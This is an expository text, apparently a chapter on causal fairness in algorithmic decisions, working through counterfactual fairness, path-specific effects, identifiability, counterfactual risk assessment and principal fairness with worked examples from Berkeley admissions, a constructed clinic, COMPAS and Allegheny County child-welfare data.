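The calculation has three steps. In the two-department model of Berkeley, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments admit 10%, regardless of the applicant's sex. The example here is a woman who applied to arts.

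1. Infer the background factors. Women in the model apply to science if their inclination toward it, U_Z, is below 0.5. This applicant chose arts, so her U_Z is between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. Change the attribute. Set G to 0 and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute what follows. Men apply to science if U_Z is below 0.7, which covers 40% of her possible values. Her chance of admission as a man would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

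Her actual chance was 0.10, so the admission decisions fail the criterion even though the committees ignore sex. A woman who applied to science would have applied there as a man too, so her chance is 0.80 either way.

The answer also depends on the evidence used in the first step. If we know that the arts department rejected her, her interview impression can't have been among the best 10%, and her chance of admission as a man falls to 0.31. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss this kind of quantity as a "probability of sufficiency". Kusner and colleagues' definition uses only the person's group and other characteristics as evidence, not the decision.

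### One person, similar people and everyone

"The same had their attribute been different" has at least three readings, and the two-department model gives each a different comparison.

| Reading | Who is compared | Admission as women | Admission as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A woman with U_Z = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.3 | Rejected (arts) | Admitted (science) |
| Similar people | Women who applied to arts | 10% | 38% |
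| Everyone | The whole population | 45% | 59% |

The strictest reading requires each person's decision to stay the same when the protected attribute changes, where a person is one setting of the background factors. Kusner and colleagues describe their criterion as one for individuals, but their formula contains probabilities. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this ambiguous, because nothing is left to chance once we know a person's background factors. The other reading, which they call "population-level", averages only over people who share the same recorded characteristics. The two readings coincide when the recorded characteristics determine the background factors exactly.

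Averaging over everyone is a much weaker test. Kusner and colleagues point out that it would permit strong discrimination against half the population if the other half benefited equally. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented start-up where this happens. Among younger applicants, women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than equally educated men, and among older applicants, men are 20 points less likely to be hired than equally educated women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average effect of sex is zero. Averaging over women alone gives a disadvantage of between 3 and 4 points, because the women tend to be younger. The full 20-point differences appear only when the age groups are analysed separately.

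### Dividing the gap into effects

Plečko and Bareinboim organize the possible sources of a gap with a "standard fairness model", a causal graph with four sets of variables. Group membership G may affect the mediators M and the outcome Y. The covariates C may affect M and Y and may share hidden causes with G, but G does not affect C. The mediators may affect Y. The model rules out any other hidden causes shared between these sets.

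For members of group 1, the effects are differences between rates. Y(0, M(1)) is the outcome a person would have as a member of group 0 if their mediators kept the values they have in group 1.

- The total effect is P(Y(1)=1 | G=1) − P(Y(0)=1 | G=1), the difference that group membership makes by every causal route.
- The direct effect is P(Y(1)=1 | G=1) − P(Y(0, M(1))=1 | G=1), the part that doesn't pass through the mediators.
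- The indirect effect is P(Y(0, M(1))=1 | G=1) − P(Y(0)=1 | G=1), the part that does.
- The spurious effect is P(Y(0)=1 | G=1) − P(Y(0)=1 | G=0). It compares different people under the same group membership, so it reflects differences that group membership did not cause.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Adding the spurious effect gives the observed gap.

In the clinic, treatment is a mediator between group and bad outcomes. Severity could be a mediator too, if belonging to group 1 makes people sicker, for instance by exposing them to worse housing. Severity would instead be a covariate if some hidden factor, such as region of birth, influenced both group and severity.

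| Role of severity | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| Mediator | 0 | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 |

The total effect of group is 0.062 in the first row and 0.124 in the second. The clinic's records are the same in both, so the analyst needs information from another source to determine how the difference in severity arose.

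Plečko and Bareinboim connect these effects to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute in a decision, which corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice produces unequal results, which can involve indirect and spurious effects. The law may excuse some of these effects, for example when an employer needs a qualification that one group holds less often.

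Counterfactual fairness does not account for spurious effects. If severity is a covariate, the criterion permits a prediction that uses it, so it does not address half of the clinic's gap. Kusner and colleagues reply that if this seems unfair, the list of protected attributes is incomplete. For example, if race is protected and a mother's race affects her child's, the mother's race should be protected too.

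This remedy works when the causes of the attribute are known and recorded, but often they are not. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of China's one-child policy, which shifted the sex ratio toward males and mainly affected urban areas. Sex and location could therefore be associated without either causing the other. They also tested two datasets common in fairness research. In COMPAS, a dataset on predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, race is associated with age and sex. In Adult, sex is associated with age and race. All these associations are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but neither dataset records what might have produced them.

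### Outcomes that combine two hypothetical worlds

A direct effect is harder to define than a total effect because it involves Y(0, M(1)), the outcome if the person were in group 0 but the mediator had the value it would take if they were in group 1. No single hypothetical world produces this combination, because G can be set to only one value in each.

*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) calls such an outcome a nested counterfactual. In its example, exercise may prevent heart disease partly by improving cholesterol. To find out how much exercise helps in other ways, we have to compare exercising with not exercising while holding cholesterol at the level that one of the two would produce.

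They begin by "unnesting" the expression, which means listing the values that the mediator could take:

P(Y(0, M(1))=1) = Σ_m P(Y(0, m)=1 and M(1)=m).

Each term still joins two worlds. If the background factors behind the mediator are independent of those behind the outcome, the term becomes a product, P(Y(0, m)=1) × P(M(1)=m). If G has no hidden causes in common with M or Y, both parts of the product can come from records. With covariates, the same steps within each kind of person give

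direct effect for group 1 = Σ_c P(C=c | G=1) × Σ_m P(M=m | G=1, C=c) × [P(Y=1 | G=1, M=m, C=c) − P(Y=1 | G=0, M=m, C=c)].

The independence assumption is somewhat suspect because it relates how a person would respond in one group to the mediator value they would have in the other, and no experiment can observe both for the same person.

To see the formula at work, take treatment as the outcome and severity as the only mediator. The question is then how much the clinic's decisions respond to group membership itself. The observed gap in treatment is 42% − 62% = −20 points. With no covariates, the formula gives

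direct effect = 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.26.

The indirect effect is 0.68 − 0.62 = 0.06, because group 1's greater severity leads the clinic to treat more of its members. The 20-point gap therefore understates the direct effect by 6 points.

The size of a direct effect can also depend on which group's mediators stay fixed. For the six Berkeley departments, we assume that no hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in.

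| Departments held at | Admission at women's rates | Admission at men's rates | Direct effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's actual choices | 30.4% | 30.2% | +0.1 points |
| Men's actual choices | 51.6% | 44.5% | +7.1 points |

(The first difference is 0.1 before rounding.) If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, 555 of the women would have got in instead of 557. Women's largest advantage was in department A, which admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. Only 6% of the women applied there, so that department gets little weight in the first row and much more in the second. Someone asking how the committees treated the women who actually applied would want the first row.

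The 51.6% that results from randomly giving women the men's distribution of departments is also the average of Y(1, M(0)), in which each person keeps the department they would have chosen as a man. The two averages are equal here because of the no-confounding assumption. They can differ if a hidden trait affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission, because assigning departments at random removes the trait's influence on department.

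### Following particular paths

Direct and indirect effects are special cases of path-specific effects. A path-specific effect measures what happens when group membership changes along chosen routes through the causal graph and stays the same along the others. This lets an analyst treat some routes as fair. If choosing a department is a fair reason for a difference in admissions, the analyst tests only the arrow from sex to the decision. The two-department model passes this test, although it failed counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues accept that path-specific versions of their criterion are sometimes desirable.

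Suppose severity is a mediator in the clinic. Group can then affect bad outcomes through the treatment decision alone, through severity alone, or through severity and then treatment. If only the treatment decision responded as though the patients were in group 0, the bad-outcome rate would fall by 0.062, from 0.398 to 0.336. Changing severity as well would lower it by another 0.062, to 0.274.

The second step is hard to split. Isolating the route from severity through treatment would require doctors to treat each group 1 patient according to the severity that patient would have had in group 0, while the patient's actual severity still affected the outcome directly. The analyst needs to know both severities for the same patient, but the records give only overall shares, 60% severe as group 1 and 40% as group 0.

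Two models consistent with those shares yield different bad-outcome rates. In the first, belonging to group 1 never makes anyone healthier, so a third of the severe patients would have been mild in group 0 and everyone else would be unchanged. The rate would be 0.410. In the second, a patient's severity in one group is unrelated to their severity in the other, and the rate would be 0.416. Both rates exceed the actual 0.398 because many severe patients would receive treatment at the rate for mild ones.

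### Which effects the records determine

Plečko and Bareinboim show that, under the standard fairness model, total, direct and indirect effects are identifiable when averaged over the whole population, one group, or people with the same covariates. Spurious effects are identifiable for the population and for comparisons between groups. Effects on a particular individual, or among people selected by their mediators or outcomes, are not identifiable except in trivial cases, such as when an effect must be zero because the graph has no path for it.

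In the clinic example, the table gives the total effect of group on bad outcomes, with severity as a covariate and treatment as a mediator.

| People | Rate as group 1 | Rate as group 0 | Total effect | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.360 | 0.305 | 0.055 | Yes |
| Group 1 | 0.398 | 0.336 | 0.062 | Yes |
| Group 0 | 0.322 | 0.274 | 0.048 | Yes |
| Severe cases | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | Yes |
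| Mild cases | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Severe, untreated, in group 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 or 0.46 | 0.18 or 0.24 | No |

The last row has two values because the result depends on who would have received treatment in group 0. Suppose doctors rank severe patients by an unrecorded impression unrelated to their prospects, and treat the top 50% in group 1 but the top 80% in group 0. Then 60% of the untreated patients in group 1 would have received treatment had they been in group 0, and the bad-outcome rate for all the untreated patients in group 1 would have been 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52.

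The clinic's records would look the same if a patient's impression on doctors in one group were unrelated to the impression the same patient would make in the other. In that case, 80% of the untreated patients would have received treatment, for a rate of 0.46. Some treated patients would also have gone untreated in group 0, which brings the average effect among all severe patients in group 1 back to 0.09.

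Counterfactual fairness is unidentifiable whenever mediators exist. A person's recorded mediators result from their actual group, but the criterion depends on the outcome that different mediators would have produced. Knowing every arrow in the causal graph doesn't solve this. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the effects behind the criterion remain unidentifiable even if the graph has no hidden common causes. Extra assumptions can help, for example that changing group never raises a mediator for some people and lowers it for others. Without such assumptions, an analyst may still be able to calculate bounds on the effects.

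An analyst can estimate the identifiable effects without knowing the full causal graph. The analyst has to sort the variables into covariates and mediators, but Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows within each set don't affect the results. Someone studying COMPAS could therefore group juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge as mediators without deciding how they influence one another.

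For graphs that don't fit this template, Correa and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a formula for a nested counterfactual whenever one exists, and it can also use data from experiments. In one of their examples, the covariate and the outcome share a hidden cause, but the rate is still identifiable from ordinary records.

The average effect of 0.09 among severe cases means that group membership makes the difference between a good and a bad outcome for at least 9% of them. Even if the average effect were zero, group membership could still change the outcome for some individuals, because harms and benefits could cancel out.

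### A salary example

Plečko and Bareinboim use an invented company to show how far counterfactual fairness can depend on things the data leave open. Women there perform better than men, but an executive's unconscious bias gives men higher pay for the same performance. With G=1 for women, performance M and salary Y follow

M = U_M − (1 − G)

Y = M + (1 − G) + U_Y,

where U_M and U_Y are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The outcome is an amount here instead of a yes-or-no event, and both scales are relative to the average for women.

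Being a man lowers performance by 1, which would lower salary by 1, but the executive's bias adds 1 back. Every woman would therefore earn the same salary if she were a man, so the salaries satisfy all three readings of counterfactual fairness. The executive is still biased, because the salaries of a man and a woman with the same performance differ by 1 on average.

The second model changes only the equation for men's performance, from U_M − 1 to −U_M − 1. U_M has a normal distribution centered on zero, so −U_M has the same distribution, and so does men's performance under both models. The causal graph and the distribution of sex, performance and salary also stay the same. The table compares the models for three women with U_Y = 0.

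| Woman's U_M | Her performance and salary | Salary as a man, first model | Salary as a man, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the second model, women who perform well would have performed badly as men, and women who perform badly would have performed well. Their salaries would change by −2 × U_M, which averages zero over all women but not over women with the same recorded performance. The salaries therefore violate counterfactual fairness for individuals and for similar people. Even an experiment that assigned sex at random would not distinguish the models, because it would never show the same person's performance both as a woman and as a man.

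Few people would find the second model believable. An analyst could rule it out by assuming that people keep their rank when their sex changes, as Bothmann and colleagues did in their credit example. That assumption may be reasonable, but the verdict would then depend on it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on assumptions. They require a causal model as an input, describe assumptions about counterfactuals as generally unfalsifiable, and recommend treating such models as provisional.

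Both models give the same average direct and indirect effects. Being a man adds 1 to salary directly and subtracts 1 through performance, so an analyst using these effects would find the executive's bias without choosing between the models. This is a strong reason to prefer these effects for auditing existing decisions.

The cancellation is harder to judge. If performance is a fair basis for pay, the women deserve to earn more than they do, and counterfactual fairness fails to detect an injustice. But someone might think that the women's better performance is unfairly caused by their sex, perhaps because managers give them the easier assignments. On that view, equal pay is fair, and removing only the executive's bias would leave men worse off through no fault of their own. To use a path-specific criterion, the analyst must choose between these views.

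Kusner and colleagues also have a reasonable answer to critics who would settle for averages. These critics make an unstated claim about individual counterfactuals when they assume that an average effect of zero hides no opposing effects, and Kusner and colleagues would rather state the assumption openly. The salary example is no reason to leave it unstated, but it shows that two analysts with unlimited data and the same graph could reach opposite verdicts.

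### Whether an intervention on race or sex has a clear meaning

All these effects depend on the assumption that "if she had been a man" describes a definite change. Naimi (2016) reports heavy debate over whether social characteristics such as race can have causal effects in this sense, but little controversy over exposures that someone could assign.

One difficulty is consistency, the assumption that failed in the clinic when "treated" covered both a full course and a shorter one. The phrase "if she had been a man" also covers two different changes. Changing only the sex written on a Berkeley application would leave the applicant's schooling and choice of department alone, which isolates the direct effect. A different sex from conception might have changed the subjects she studied, where she applied and whether she applied to graduate school at all, so it gives something closer to the total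 effect.

According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many authors think race and ethnicity do not meet the requirement for a well-defined intervention. Some want every observational study to specify the ideal randomized trial it imitates, which would seem to exclude characteristics nobody can assign. Others deny that causes must be tied to possible interventions.

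Plečko and Bareinboim side with the second camp on this point. They note that a structural causal model gives the effect of race or sex a precise meaning even if nobody could or would set either by intervention. This is true, but people can still disagree about whether such a model can describe people correctly. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for several more specific changes, which may be feasible separately but impossible together. They think denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive, because the chains of events leading from them to people's outcomes are what make the unfairness real.

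Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They challenge modularity, the assumption that one mechanism in a model can change while the others stay the same. Applied to sex, modularity implies that sex exists apart from social practices and causes things such as a person's choice of department. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex a social category, so removing them would leave a biological feature without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination wrong.

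On this view, the arrow from sex to department at Berkeley may be a mistake, because it treats a category as separate from something that partly defines it. Adding more variables to the graph would not fix this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want analysts to ask how the social meaning of the group would change if the features that constitute it were different.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest against total effects, which require imagining a person's entire life going differently. It is less clear what should replace total effects. If women began applying to engineering in large numbers, a defender of the causal graph would say that the effect of sex on applications had changed, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could say that the meaning of being a woman had changed. Application records would fit both descriptions, but the second provides no rate that a court or regulator could compare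 with the observed one.

One practical reply is to intervene on perceived identity instead. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives two examples that authors have described as well defined: the race stated on a job application, and the race randomly assigned to fictitious patients before clinicians diagnose them. In the constructed clinic, researchers could show doctors the same records with different group labels. If the doctors decided as they do in ordinary practice, changing the label from group 1 to group 0 would raise the treatment rate by 30 points for severe cases and 20 for mild ones. Averaged over group 1's mix of severity, this gives the same 26-point direct effect as before, without requiring anyone to imagine how a patient's life would have gone in the other group.

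Such an experiment covers only the decision being tested, so it would miss unequal treatment earlier in life that made group 1 sicker. The results can also be hard to interpret, because a name on a job application may suggest social class as well as race. According to the article, some authors still find the meaning of discrimination ambiguous in these studies.

Another reply is to intervene on a later variable and leave the attribute alone. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal interpretation of regressions on race that requires no hypothetical change to race. They ask how much of a racial gap would remain if people's socioeconomic circumstances were more alike, and stress that the meaning of the answer depends on whether the regression adjusts for circumstances early or late in life. Jackson and VanderWeele's study of wages, which equalized childhood status and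 test scores, takes the same approach.

An analyst can sometimes use the same calculation for both kinds of question. If severity is a covariate, 0.336 is the bad-outcome rate that group 1 would have if its members had belonged to group 0. It is also the rate that group 1 would have if the clinic treated group 1 patients at the same rate as group 0 patients of the same severity. An analyst who doubts that the first description makes sense can use the second without changing the number.

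To apply counterfactual fairness to one woman's application or salary, an analyst must know which department she would have chosen, or how well she would have performed, if she had been a man. The analyst cannot learn this by changing the sex recorded in her file, or by giving women as a group the men's distribution of departments.

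## A model's error rates in a hypothetical population

Equalized odds compares predictions with recorded outcomes, but the recorded outcome is sometimes the wrong standard. If a clinic uses a risk score to decide whom to treat, the score should predict how patients would fare without treatment, and the clinic can observe this only for untreated patients. Here, Y(0) and Y(1) again mean a person's outcome without and with treatment, not their outcome as a member of one group or the other.

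### How effective help hides risk

In the constructed clinic, 70% of severe patients in both groups would have a bad outcome without treatment. The recorded rates are 55% in group 1 and 46% in group 0, because the clinic treats a larger share of group 0. A model trained on recorded outcomes would therefore predict a lower risk for severe patients in group 0, although only their treatment rates differ.

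A better treatment would make the problem worse. Suppose it prevented every bad outcome among the severe patients who received it. In group 0, only the 20% of severe patients who go untreated would then have bad outcomes, at a rate of 70%, so the recorded rate for all severe patients would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The rate for mild patients would still be 15%. A model trained on these records would rank severe patients as lower risk than mild ones, and a clinic that followed this ranking would stop treating the people who benefit most.

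In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) propose predicting Y(0) instead. They train their model only on untreated cases, so it estimates P(Y=1 | Z=0, C=c), which equals the risk without treatment under the same assumptions as the central formula.

Coston and colleagues change the treatment rather than the protected attribute, partly because changing the attribute could harm the people it is meant to protect. A girl may be at risk of failing an exam because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she had been male all along, she might not need a tutor, but she needs one now.

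### Checking predictions against the outcome without treatment

Suppose the clinic has a tool that flags every severe patient as high-risk. Its true positive rate should be the share it flags among patients who would have a bad outcome without treatment, and its false positive rate should be the share it flags among those who would not. The table compares these rates with two common substitutes.

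| Outcomes used | True positives, group 1 | True positives, group 0 | False positives, group 1 | False positives, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, all patients | 82.9% | 67.2% | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Recorded, untreated patients only | 78.9% | 48.3% | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| Without treatment, all patients | 84.0% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% |

Using all the recorded outcomes inflates the false positive rates, because flagged patients whom treatment saved count as false positives. Using only untreated patients removes that error but introduces another, because the clinic treats severe cases more often, which leaves the untreated patients unusually healthy. The gap in true positive rates widens from 14 points to 31.

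Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator to get the last row from real records. It replaces each person's outcome with their term in the doubly robust formula, under a rule that treats nobody:

u_i = m(0, c_i) + w_i × (y_i − m(0, c_i)),

where w_i is 1 / P(Z=0 | c_i) for untreated people and 0 for treated ones. With ŷ_i = 1 for people the tool flags, the rates are

true positive rate = Σ_i ŷ_i u_i / Σ_i u_i

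false positive rate = Σ_i ŷ_i (1 − u_i) / Σ_i (1 − u_i).

Group 1 has 600 severe patients, half of whom went untreated. Each treated patient counts as 0.7. An untreated patient counts as 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3 after a bad outcome and 0.7 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.7 after a good one. The total is 300 × 0.7 + 210 × 1.3 − 90 × 0.7 = 420, the number who would have had a bad outcome if nobody had received treatment. The 400 mild patients add 80, which brings the group's total to 500, so the true positive rate is 420 / 500 = 84%.

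### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The record of each call had over 1,000 characteristics, including the allegations and the family's history with public agencies. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was a further referral to the hotline within six months. The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another only on those that led to no investigation.

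The choice of evaluation changed which model looked better. The model trained on all calls did better when judged by recorded outcomes, but the two models performed equally well on uninvestigated calls alone. In the doubly robust evaluation, the model of risk without investigation did better, and the model trained on all calls underestimated risk, especially for families who had been investigated.

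The evaluations also gave different results by race. The model of risk without investigation looked poorly calibrated against recorded outcomes, meaning that its scores did not match outcome rates equally well for Black and white families. Workers investigated Black families more often, which lowered those families' recorded risk. The same model was well calibrated for both groups in the doubly robust evaluation.

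Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues compared the two models using social workers' later decisions. If the county kept investigating about half of all calls, the model of risk without investigation would select 73% of the cases in which workers later placed a child outside the home, while the other model would select just over half. The first model scored 0.62 at ranking cases by the chance of placement, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. The second scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

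These checks support the doubly robust result, but they assume that social workers judge risk well. Placement is also an agency decision, not a direct measure of harm. The main estimate depends on the records containing whatever the hotline workers relied on. Coston and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for such detailed files but cannot test it.

### Why equal observed error rates can mislead

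Coston and colleagues describe a school where tutoring sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and a model flags exactly those students. Twenty of the flagged boys get tutors and pass. The model's false positive rate, calculated from the recorded results, is then 20 / 80 = 25% for boys and zero for girls. But the model correctly identified every student who needed help, so changing it to close this gap would make it less accurate.

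They prove that equal observed rates imply equal rates without treatment only if certain differences between the groups happen to cancel out. For the overall rate of bad outcomes, two conditions are enough:

- People with the same Y(0) are equally likely to get treatment whatever their group.
- Treatment, and the outcome people would have with it, follow the same joint distribution in each group.

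Equalized odds needs further conditions. The proof holds even with hidden confounders. Coston and colleagues think the further conditions will usually fail where past decisions were biased.

In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, 71% of one group and 40% of the other received a treatment that cut risk by 90%. The original scores had equal error rates for outcomes without treatment. The researchers then used a standard method to equalize the observed error rates. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the error rate, measured as 1 minus the average score, was 0.50 in both groups before the adjustment. Afterward it was 0.58 in the group that got more treatment and 0.64 in the group that got less. A decision-maker using the adjusted scores would overlook more people in the group that had received less treatment.

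### Counterfactual equalized odds

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments* did not provide a way to build a fair predictor. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) developed a method for building one under counterfactual equalized odds, which is equalized odds with errors judged against Y(0) instead of the recorded outcome.

Another tutoring example motivates the criterion. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The school already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need them and 40% of the majority students who do. In both groups, a new tool flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds.

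Suppose tutoring always works. Of the minority students who need a tutor, 60% got one and passed. The tool flags 10% of those students and 80% of the rest, which comes to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of minority students who need a tutor. Of the majority students who need one, 40% got one and passed, so the tool flags 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52%. If the school then gave tutors to only the flagged students, the share of students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38% for the minority and rise from 40% to 52% for the majority.

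Among students who need help, a tool that satisfies the counterfactual criterion would flag the same share of each group. Staff would then also give tutors to the same share of each group if they act only on the flag and on information that, among students with the same need, is unrelated to both the flag and group. Otherwise, they could still give out tutors unequally.

The method takes an existing yes-or-no flag and changes it at random, using four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag. A linear program finds the probabilities that give the smallest weighted sum of error rates while keeping the gaps between groups within chosen limits. The user sets the weight for each kind of error. Estimating the error rates requires detailed records and the doubly robust formula, but the finished tool needs only the person's group and original flag.

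With both types of error weighted equally and no gap allowed between the groups, the method removes 11% of the clinic tool's flags in group 1 and adds flags to 15% of the unflagged patients in group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 32%, and the share of patients the tool misclassifies rises from 25% to 29%.

The adjustment has a serious drawback if a flag leads to treatment. About 68 severe patients in group 1, each with a 70% risk, lose their flags, while about 89 mild patients in group 0, each with a 20% risk, gain one. The adjusted tool also treats people differently because of their group, which may be unlawful in some settings.

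Mishler and colleagues tried the method on the COMPAS reoffending scores of 5,278 Black and white defendants. They counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest, and estimated whether each would have reoffended within two years if released. The table shows the results with gaps limited to 5 points. (The article's figures for the gaps appear to swap the two kinds of error, so these are the rates themselves.)

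| | Black defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, before | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of the scores, and the overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. It relabeled 9% of high-risk Black defendants as low-risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk. False positive rates therefore became more equal mostly because the method labeled more white defendants high-risk, which does little for the Black defendants whom the tool had wrongly flagged. Mishler and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS because the three-day rule is somewhat arbitrary and they adjusted for only sex, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge.

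Equal error rates also don't guarantee a useful tool, because a method can satisfy that criterion by flagging almost nobody or everyone. In the Allegheny County data, the method flagged almost nobody when false positives counted more than 1.5 times as much as false negatives, and everyone when false negatives counted more than twice as much as false positives.

### Cases that always receive the intervention

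Positivity requires only that every kind of case sometimes goes without the intervention. If the clinic treated every severe patient, its records would contain no information about severe patients' risk without treatment. The tool's true positive rate in group 1 could then be anything from 0 to 88% (600 / 680), depending on that risk.

Near-certain treatment is also a problem because it produces extreme weights. Mishler and colleagues therefore dropped the roughly 20% of calls with an estimated probability of investigation above 99%. They argue that workers don't need a risk score for cases they are bound to investigate. Including these calls changed the results little.

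Excluding decisions that workers are certain about is sensible if the tool will only guide uncertain ones, but the error rates then describe only the remaining cases. Workers may be certain about one group more often than another, perhaps because of bias, and the audit would leave those decisions out. In the clinic, dropping the severe patients would remove everyone the tool flags.

### Principal fairness

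Counterfactual equalized odds compares people who would have the same outcome without treatment. Some of them would do badly even with treatment, so they have less claim to it. Principal fairness, proposed by Imai and Jiang, addresses this by using both potential outcomes, Y(0) without treatment and Y(1) with it. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines it as requiring that people with the same Y(0) and Y(1) be equally likely to receive treatment, whatever their group.

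No record shows the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. The clinic's data imply that 70% of severe patients would have a bad outcome without treatment and 40% would have one with it, but there is more than one way to divide the patients by their two outcomes that fits those rates.

| Type of severe patient | Without treatment | With treatment | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
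| Helped | Bad | Good | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed | Good | Bad | 0% | 30% |
| Bad either way | Bad | Bad | 40% | 10% |
| Good either way | Good | Good | 30% | 0% |

A randomized experiment would not distinguish these models, because it would show the same 70% and 40% under both. Plečko and Bareinboim prove in general that neither observational nor experimental data identify principal fairness.

The uncertainty can even change which group appears to be at a disadvantage. Suppose the clinic randomly treats 80% of severe patients and 50% of mild ones in both groups. If treatment never harms anyone, 74.5% of the people it would help in group 1 receive it, compared with 70% in group 0. Without that assumption, treatment could help as many as 20% of mild patients, and the share it would help could differ between the groups. If it would help 30% of severe and 20% of mild patients in group 1, and 60%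 and 10% in group 0, the figures would be 71% and 74%, putting group 1 at a disadvantage even though the records are the same.

The ambiguity disappears if we assume that treatment never makes anyone worse off. Everyone who would do well without treatment would then also do well with it, so treatment must help exactly 30% of severe patients. This assumption might suit a tutoring program, but surgery can kill people who would otherwise have survived.

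Even when the criterion is identifiable, decisions that seem reasonable can fail it. In an invented cancer example from Plečko and Bareinboim, men tend to be more severely ill, and surgery helps men and women of the same severity equally often. Doctors operate on everyone above a certain severity. They operate on 7/8 of the men whom surgery would help but only half of the women, because more of those women have milder illness. The doctors can't see which individual patients would benefit. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose comparing people with the same expected benefit, which can be determined from the records. The doctors' rule satisfies that criterion, as does treating both clinic groups at the same rate for each severity.

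### Why an accurate model can have unequal error rates

The clinic's tool has a true positive rate of 84% in group 1 and 70% in group 0, measured against outcomes without treatment. The rates differ because group 1 has a larger share of severe patients, not because its risk estimates are wrong for either group. Severe patients have a 70% risk in both groups, and mild patients have a 20% risk. Larger shares of both the bad and the good outcomes in group 1 therefore occur among people the tool flags, which raises the group's true positive and false positive rates, respectively.

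*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for optimal models, whose scores equal the true outcome rate among people with the same inputs. Optimality does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the causal structures the paper examines. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect differences between the groups' circumstances, even with unlimited data and no flaw in the model.

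Their remedy is to compare groups after giving them the same distribution of one control variable, V. For each group g, they weight everyone in the pooled population in proportion to P(G=g | V), which makes the distribution of V match that group's. They then subtract the weighted performance from the group's actual performance:

T_g = performance in group g − weighted performance in the pooled population.

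If T_g is zero, the difference in V accounts for the group's difference in performance. The weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, which avoids the extreme weights that could arise from weighting each group to match the whole population.

In the clinic example, let V be severity. The weight for each severity level is the share of patients at that level who are in group 1, which is 60% for severe patients and 40% for mild ones.

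| Outcome and measure | Group 1 | Pooled population, weighted | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment: true positive rate | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0 |
| Without treatment: false positive rate | 36.0% | 36.0% | 0 |
| Without treatment: bad outcomes among flagged | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Recorded: true positive rate | 82.9% | 83.0% | −0.1 |
| Recorded: false positive rate | 44.9% | 46.4% | −1.6 |
| Recorded: bad outcomes among flagged | 55.0% | 51.4% | 3.6 |

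Severity explains the whole gap in outcomes without treatment, but differences remain in recorded outcomes because the clinic treats the groups unequally at the same severity. Pfohl and colleagues use recorded outcomes, so an auditor of a tool that guides treatment would benefit from correcting for treatment first. The last figure also understates the difference between the groups, which is 9 points among severe patients, because most severe patients in the pool are from group 1.

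### Which variable to control for

The right control depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but people with the same inputs have the same outcome rate. This holds in the clinic for outcomes without treatment.

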